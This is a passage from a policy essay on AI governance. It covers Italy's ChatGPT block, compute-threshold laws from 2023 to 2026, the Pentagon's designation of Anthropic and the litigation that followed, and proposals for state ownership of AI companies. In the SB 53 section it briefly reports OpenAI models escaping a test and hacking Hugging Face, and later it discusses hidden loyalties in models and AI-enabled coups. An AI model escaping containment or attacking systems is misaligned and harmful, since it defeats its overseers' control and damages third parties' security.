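The Italian case gives a reason to distrust early estimates. Kreitmeir and Raschky published the 50% figure while the block was still in force. Almost a year later, they replaced that study with one that found no significant overall fall in output.

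### Quick concessions or an empty gesture

Defenders of the Garante can point out that it needed no new law to act. Within a month it had obtained privacy notices and opt-outs that OpenAI had not offered at launch, and the measured harm to programmers was small. The restriction was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended for technologies whose effects nobody can predict.

Bertomeu thinks the regulator acted recklessly. "No one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT," he told Savat (2023) in *A cautionary tale*, a university news article. He also criticized the agency for not consulting the people affected or elected officials. The complaint about elected officials is weak, since EU law deliberately makes data protection authorities independent of them. No rival company or campaign group seems to have been behind the order, which also counts in the Garante's favour. But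 the complaint about users is fair, because millions of people had begun to use ChatGPT and the Garante gave them no warning.

The gains were also modest, mostly notices and online forms. A child could pass the age check by typing a false age, and a court overturned the fine. None of the studies measured whether anyone's privacy improved, so nobody knows whether the block did more good than harm.

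The Garante could probably have won the same concessions without the block. Everything it obtained was in its order of 11 April, which set deadlines. It could have issued that order first and threatened a block if OpenAI missed them. In the Garante's defence, OpenAI had no recognized office in Europe, and officials could not be sure that the company would take a letter from them seriously. But the violations were already four months old, and waiting another two or three weeks to see whether OpenAI would respond would have done little harm.

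## Rules based on training compute, 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, after Italy's regulator acted against a chatbot that millions of people were using, the heads of the leading AI companies asked governments for rules on models that nobody had built yet. American and European lawmakers wrote several such rules over the next three years, and most applied to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. By the end of 2026, some of the most capable models in the world fell below the usual American threshold.

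### The warnings of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take licences away. He said that a threshold for computing power would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but that it might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he thought more accurate but harder.

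Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it.

The one-sentence warning was too short to explain how extinction would happen, and no one had demonstrated it. The company heads also had products to sell, and critics suspected them of wanting licences that would keep competitors out. Officials therefore had a grave warning from people who knew the technology well, but very little evidence to test it against. The US government began by collecting more information, which was a reasonable first step.

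### Why lawmakers counted operations

A law on dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before their release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that training compute is an imperfect measure but supports it mainly as an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The measure also spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year.

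The standard estimate for a language model is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. This total is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

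| Rule | Threshold | What it required above the threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Safety plans, audits, a means of shutdown and liability | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
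| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | A licence to export unpublished model weights | The Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with further duties for firms earning over $500 million a year | Published safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Close to California's | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
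| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Close to California's | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Two federal rules that did not last

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers, and it set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the order's separate reporting duty for clusters of chips that have very fast connections between them and can perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

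No model publicly known at the time had reached 10²⁶ operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation. It banned nothing, and it required the Commerce Department to keep the threshold up to date. The order was a proportionate response to an untested warning and imposed little burden, but a later president could revoke it. Trump did so on his first day back in office, before the department had finished writing its permanent reporting rule.

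A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups and limited the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. It also required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Chipmakers and many foreign governments objected. On 13 May 2025, four months after the rule was issued and two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule, partly because it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class partners. The reversal caused little disruption because most of the rule had never applied.

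### The fight over SB 1047

California's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, was much more ambitious. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training a covered model, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

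Supporters included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2023 statement, and more than 100 employees of AI companies. They argued that the bill mostly wrote the large developers' existing voluntary commitments into law. They said a company that could spend $100 million on one training run could also afford to test the resulting model, and that no start-up would spend close to that much. They also thought it foolish to wait for a catastrophe before legislating.

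Opponents, including the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng and several California Democrats in Congress, objected to regulating a general-purpose technology rather than its harmful uses. A developer cannot foresee everything a customer will do with a model, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from altering them. Opponents feared that the risk of lawsuits would lead companies to stop publishing the weights that academics and small firms rely on. Many also considered the catastrophes speculative and thought Congress should deal with any that threatened the whole nation.

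OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, but its opposition was still awkward because its chief executive had asked for licences the year before. Anthropic at first declined to support the bill and asked for changes. In August Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal duty of reasonable care. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

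The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a disaster, but wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic tasks, because it did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting.

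Newsom was right that a size test misses some dangerous models, but that was a poor reason for a veto. The remedy is to cover more of them, and the veto left California without a law of this kind for another 15 months. The law he eventually signed used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Transparency laws in three states

That law, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes its two tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers that also earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal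 use of models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill in the legislature and led legislators to drop provisions on safety and liability. Anthropic backed SB 53 and the later laws in New York and Illinois. OpenAI opposed SB 53.

Illinois went further than the other two states. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws are so far similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, although opponents of SB 1047 had warned of conflicting state rules.

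SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident and that Wiener considers this a mistake. One likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. Legislators had pictured an accident that hurt people, but the first big one damaged computer security without killing or injuring anyone. The law's compute threshold did not cause this gap.

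In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had fought. Three months later, a panel that Newsom had appointed also recommended a tougher version. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel's proposals include state licences for auditors, a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and limits on the use of AI to design AI. It also wanted developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research, a figure that no training threshold takes into account.

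### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's data about its training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the count includes the later stages of training, and many of the models took considerably fewer operations.

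Vladimir Nesov, a participant in that discussion, noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, the American threshold still covers the models trained with the most compute. It also still covers Anthropic, because SB 53 applies to a developer once it has trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold. But the law requires a report before release only for models above the threshold, so a developer can release a record-setting model below 10²⁶ without publishing a report on it.

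Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better training data, better optimization and new model designs among the causes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the gain in efficiency at around 400% a year. Even at a slightly lower rate, a fourfold gain each year, the effect on a fixed threshold is drastic:

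| Date | Operations needed to match a 10²⁶ model of late 2023 |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10²⁶ |
| Late 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Late 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Late 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

On these figures, a model that the 2023 order would have singled out for federal attention could now be trained with too little compute to reach even the European threshold. Real progress is less regular than these figures imply, and a method that saves compute on one kind of task may not help with another. Altman described the same problem to the Senate before any of these laws existed.

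Developers can also make a model much more capable after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan's data show that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140, largely because of reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. SB 53 counts the operations used in that stage too, but not those a model performs while answering a question, and many recent models do better when they can reason for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes any duty based on this use of computing power.

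Governments also have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders' estimates are unreliable. Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in their initial training, then cut the estimate sharply after reading Kaplan's figures.

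### The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that a threshold should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, never as the test of whether a model is dangerous. Officials should then test the selected models and revise the threshold as the technology changes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adopts this argument but forecasts a growing workload for regulators. Its median projection is 165 models above 10²⁵ operations and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

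The filter argument works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a regulator can test such a model and clear it with some paperwork. The argument is much weaker against Kaplan's evidence, because nobody takes a closer look at models that the filter lets through. The EU partly anticipated this problem. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk based on other factors, such as its abilities or number of users. The American state laws have no equivalent provision.

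Fixed compute thresholds have proved harder to revise than their defenders assumed, because the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise them, while falling compute needs are a reason to lower them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But in April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

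Ball would regulate AI companies, including everything they build and how they work, rather than individual models, because models change almost weekly and companies last longer. Recent proposals move partway toward this. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested federal rules for developers that train models above 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It wanted officials to review these criteria every year and eventually replace the compute test with one based on capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by two members of Congress in July 2026, would also reserve its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

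A lower compute threshold combined with a financial test seems the best available option. It would cover efficient models from large developers without burdening every university laboratory. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and algorithmic progress makes such a company more likely every year. Testing the model's capabilities would reveal the danger, but only if someone had a reason to run the tests.

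### Slow rules and sudden orders

Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT ten days after a data leak. By contrast, the first American state law on frontier models came into force more than two and a half years after Altman's testimony, and by then its threshold was out of date. People who think AI is dangerous can fairly object that legislation this slow will always regulate the previous generation of models.

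The delay let SB 1047's critics read the text months before it could have affected them, and Wiener rewrote it in response. None of the compute rules took a working model away from its users. When the July hack exposed a gap in SB 53, the law's supporters and a former opponent could both ask the legislature to close it. People affected by an emergency order cannot seek changes until it has already harmed them.

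The two presidential rules had fewer of these advantages. No legislature voted on either, and a new administration cancelled both within four months of taking office. Companies have trouble planning around a rule that one official can cancel at will, even though such a rule is easy to correct, as Collingridge wanted.

Legislators can also use the slow process to prepare for emergencies. Newsom's panel recommended that state officials have the power to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. A statute could specify who may give such an order, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and where the company can appeal. Without such a statute, officials in an emergency have to use whatever law they already have, as the drug inspectors did in 1937.

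## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and proposals for state ownership

At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened Anthropic with two existing laws. One would have forced the company to supply its AI model Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and the other would have shut it out of defence work as a danger to national security if it refused. Officials in the earlier cases wanted to limit a technology that worried them, whereas Hegseth wanted fewer limits on a model he praised for its "exquisite capabilities". The dispute also raised the question of whether a government that depends on such models should own the companies that make them.

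### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the court, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the contract to enforce these limits because it could not see how the military used the model.

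In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing from private brokers, and a model could combine millions of these records into personal profiles, which a promise to stay within the law would not prevent.

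Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier could hold a veto over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He argued that no commander could accept that during an attack. He made a broader argument in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), saying that many companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons, so a model they cannot use for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain.

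Both sides had reasonable positions for a contract negotiation. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms or have one of the two laws used against it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the first threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026. President Biden's reporting rules for AI developers had relied only on its information-gathering powers, but Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president compel companies to supply things.

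Agencies routinely use Title I to put government orders first. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and has hardly used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

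Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for the existing model without Anthropic's contract terms. The government could have argued that it wanted the same product on different conditions. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the product and that it sold no version without them. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on conditions slightly favours the government.

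The Pentagon might instead have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the caution it learned in training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly let the president demand something a company does not make. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused the government's request because Congress had never granted that power. The government would have a stronger case against Anthropic because the Act does authorize compulsion, but Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would make it express values it rejects, in violation of the First Amendment.

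Hegseth never had to defend either demand in court. Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably have to obey under protest while asking a judge to intervene. As Rozenshtein points out, the threat could work even if the law did not support it.

### The designation of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Shortly afterward Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

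The label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Congress created one version in 2010 because it feared tampering with computer equipment bound for military systems. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had never recorded such a concern about Anthropic. It justified the label with a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth's announcement. In the memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

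Anthropic showed in court, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the military has it. On 17 March Michael swore that such interference was "reasonably likely". His second declaration, a week later, omitted this claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

That second fear is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a trained model and testers can miss a hidden behaviour, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

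Officials also continued to act as if they trusted the company. On 4 March, two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* reported that American forces had relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran. Officials probably would not have acted this way if they feared sabotage, and may instead have wanted better terms.

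The designation was reactive by the definition used for the other cases, since Hegseth announced it before anyone had assessed the risk. But a failed negotiation prompted it, and nothing had gone wrong with the model.

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Both laws concern tampering with government technology, but the differences in their wording proved important.

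| | Section 3252, defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the court thought Hegseth acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
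| Position in early December 2026 | Designation cancelled and permanently blocked | In force, with Anthropic asking the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and made the block permanent in her August judgment. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic's speech, and the Fifth by giving the company no hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

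In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it did not matter whether Anthropic had good intentions. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks.

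If an AI company builds limits into its model's design, it can argue under the Defense Production Act that a model without them would be a new product, which the government may not be able to order. But under the 2018 law, as the majority reads it, building in those limits can be grounds for excluding the company.

Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and should cover only hostile or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she argued, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful limits the government dislikes. Henderson seems to have the better reading, because a law against tampering should not cover a supplier that openly states what its product will not do. The National Law Review notes that the majority's reading could even apply to a company that can cut off software when a customer stops paying. The majority could answer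 that Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "adversary" in the other, presumably for a reason.

The courts also disagreed about motive. The timing partly supports the appeals court's view. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused a contract term, and he announced it once Anthropic had refused. But a failed negotiation does not explain why he tried to ban contractors from all business with the company. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal probably triggered the designation, and its public criticism probably made the punishment much harsher.

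On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. In early December the request was apparently still pending. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying it.

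### Who bore the cost

Anthropic told Lin's court the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November. Lin thought her injunction had prevented most of the harm, which is plausible, though Anthropic also had many customers outside government. A smaller supplier that sold mainly to the Pentagon might not have survived.

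The ban also burdens contractors, who cannot easily tell whether it covers a personnel or accounting program that runs on Claude. The National Law Review expects some to remove all of Anthropic's products to be safe.

The designation may also discourage other developers from setting any limits. Seventeen former national security officials argued this in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They asked how a company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

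### Predictions of a government AI project

The Pentagon would not have needed to negotiate with Anthropic if it had owned Claude. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligent AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that officials would leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. He expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site, but thought the government might work with their companies through joint ventures or contracts, much as it does with the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin, rather than buy them.

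The same year, the research group Convergence Analysis predicted in *Soft Nationalization* that the US government would instead gain control gradually, by adding security rules, contract terms, export limits and oversight as each became necessary.

By December 2026, events fitted the gradual account better. Private investors still owned the leading American AI companies, but within four months the government had tried to dictate one company's contract terms and, in the June export order, barred foreigners from two of its models. But Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a war or a serious AI accident could quickly change what Congress would accept.

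### Federal shares in AI companies

In 2025 the government received a stake of about 10% in Intel, largely in return for grants that Congress had already approved. In 2026 officials and executives discussed similar stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake.

Such a stake would give the public some of the profits but very little control. It would also give the government a reason to regulate the company lightly. A 5% stake in a $2 trillion company would be worth $100 billion, so a safety rule that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the Treasury $10 billion on paper. Rivals could fairly ask whether the government would regulate them as lightly. A company that offers shares to its regulator may be hoping for lighter regulation, although it may also want to share its profits with the public or discourage officials from demanding more.

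The size of a government's stake in a company does not reliably show how much control it has. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could let officials block the sale of its model weights, or insist on terms for military use, without buying any ordinary shares.

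Some writers on the left want full public ownership. In a 2017 *Guardian* article, the political economist Nick Srnicek called for governments to nationalize Google, Facebook and Amazon, arguing that control of data pushes such businesses toward monopoly. In 2026 others made similar demands about AI companies, arguing that the public should own the results because these companies trained their models on the public's writing, built on publicly funded research and may put many people out of work. This is a good argument for sharing the profits, but a tax or a public investment fund could do that without putting the government in charge of the models.

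### The case for public ownership

Accountability is the best reason for public ownership. If AI comes to affect everyone's safety and income, voters should have some say in how people build it, and they cannot vote out a chief executive. Hegseth made this argument when he said that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. But Anthropic was only declining to sell a product for two purposes. The argument would be hard to answer if one company were setting military policy for everyone. Congress could have settled whether to allow either use by passing a law on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

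Supporters also argue that state ownership would improve security. Few companies could protect their model weights from a determined foreign government, while a state can house researchers at guarded sites, vet them and use its intelligence services to protect them, as the United States did during the Manhattan Project. But the Soviet Union obtained secrets from inside that project, and a single site with all the best models would be a major target for foreign spies.

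Finally, a single project could end the race between American companies. Today a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. A state monopoly could delay a model without that risk. But it might also speed up the race with China, whose leaders would see it as an American military programme and probably respond with their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rival states might sabotage such a project before it could succeed.

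### The case against it

A government that controlled the only very capable AI would have far more power over its citizens than any company has now. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refused. AI systems that obey every order would remove this check. The Pentagon dispute makes this worry more concrete, because domestic surveillance was one of the two uses the government would not agree to rule out.

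The state might also gain less from a takeover than it expected. It could take a company's weights and computers, but much of the skill needed to train the next model is tacit knowledge that researchers have gained from experience and never written down, and those researchers would be free to resign. Staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court even though their employers competed with it, so many researchers might well refuse to work for a military owner. Because even the best models are soon surpassed, a project that lost its staff would not keep its lead for long. This objection will weaken if AI systems become able to do most of the research.

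State ownership would also make the government the main customer and regulator of its own product. As owner it would want the model to succeed, as customer it would want few restrictions, and as regulator it would have to be willing to stop the project. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, faced a milder version of this conflict.

Price is another obstacle to state ownership. Under the Constitution, the government must compensate owners when it takes private property, so Congress would have to provide almost $2 trillion for Anthropic alone, based on its November valuation, or settle for control without ownership.

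### What a safe central project would need

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They were unsure whether merging the existing efforts would slow the international race or make the technology easier to protect. They leaned against a merger because they were more confident that it would concentrate power.

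The two wrote a longer report with Lukas Finnveden, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They advised governments to avoid a single project unless they needed one to reduce other risks. They also recommended safeguards, which a central project would need more than a private company does:

- The models refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the president and the head of the project.
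- Independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training to serve one person or group.
- Several institutions can use the most powerful capabilities, so that no single office has them to itself.
- The armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and no individual commands enough AI-controlled weapons to stage a coup.
- Legislators have technical staff who can understand what the project is doing.

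The first safeguard is a restriction built into a model against the wishes of the people in charge. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier that builds in such a restriction may be "manipulating" its product. The Pentagon could reply that it asked only for lawful uses and that a coup is unlawful. But someone has to decide whether an order is lawful when it arrives, and in a state project that person would usually work for whoever gave the order.

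The fourth safeguard is impossible if only one project exists, so a government that wanted it would have to let some private developers continue and would lose part of the benefit of ending the race. None of these safeguards existed in American law in 2026, so nationalizing a company before designing them would be very risky.

### Railways, telephones and steel mills

The United States has taken over whole industries before, usually for a short time. In December 1917, when freight cars were jammed around the eastern ports, President Wilson took control of the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. The owners kept legal title and received a guaranteed income based on their earlier profits. The government ran the railways as one network until March 1920 and lost more than $1 billion.

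In the summer of 1918 Congress let Wilson take over the telephone system, and the Post Office controlled it for a year. AT&T's managers kept running most of it, and many customers paid higher rates. In both industries the government took control of the companies without buying them and returned them when the emergency ended. It also kept the existing staff, as a government taking over an AI company would have to do.

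The best-known attempt to take over private industry without authority from Congress failed. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to begin. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during labour disputes.

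The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but Truman's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would therefore probably need a new law, rather than just a broader reading of the Act that Hegseth invoked.

Anthropic relied on the steel case in its lawsuit, arguing that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this argument but ruled for the company on other grounds. Telling agencies what to buy is much closer to a president's ordinary powers than seizing a factory. The steel case gives an AI company's owners strong protection against seizure, but much less against a president who uses purchasing or export rules to control what the company does.

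## The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

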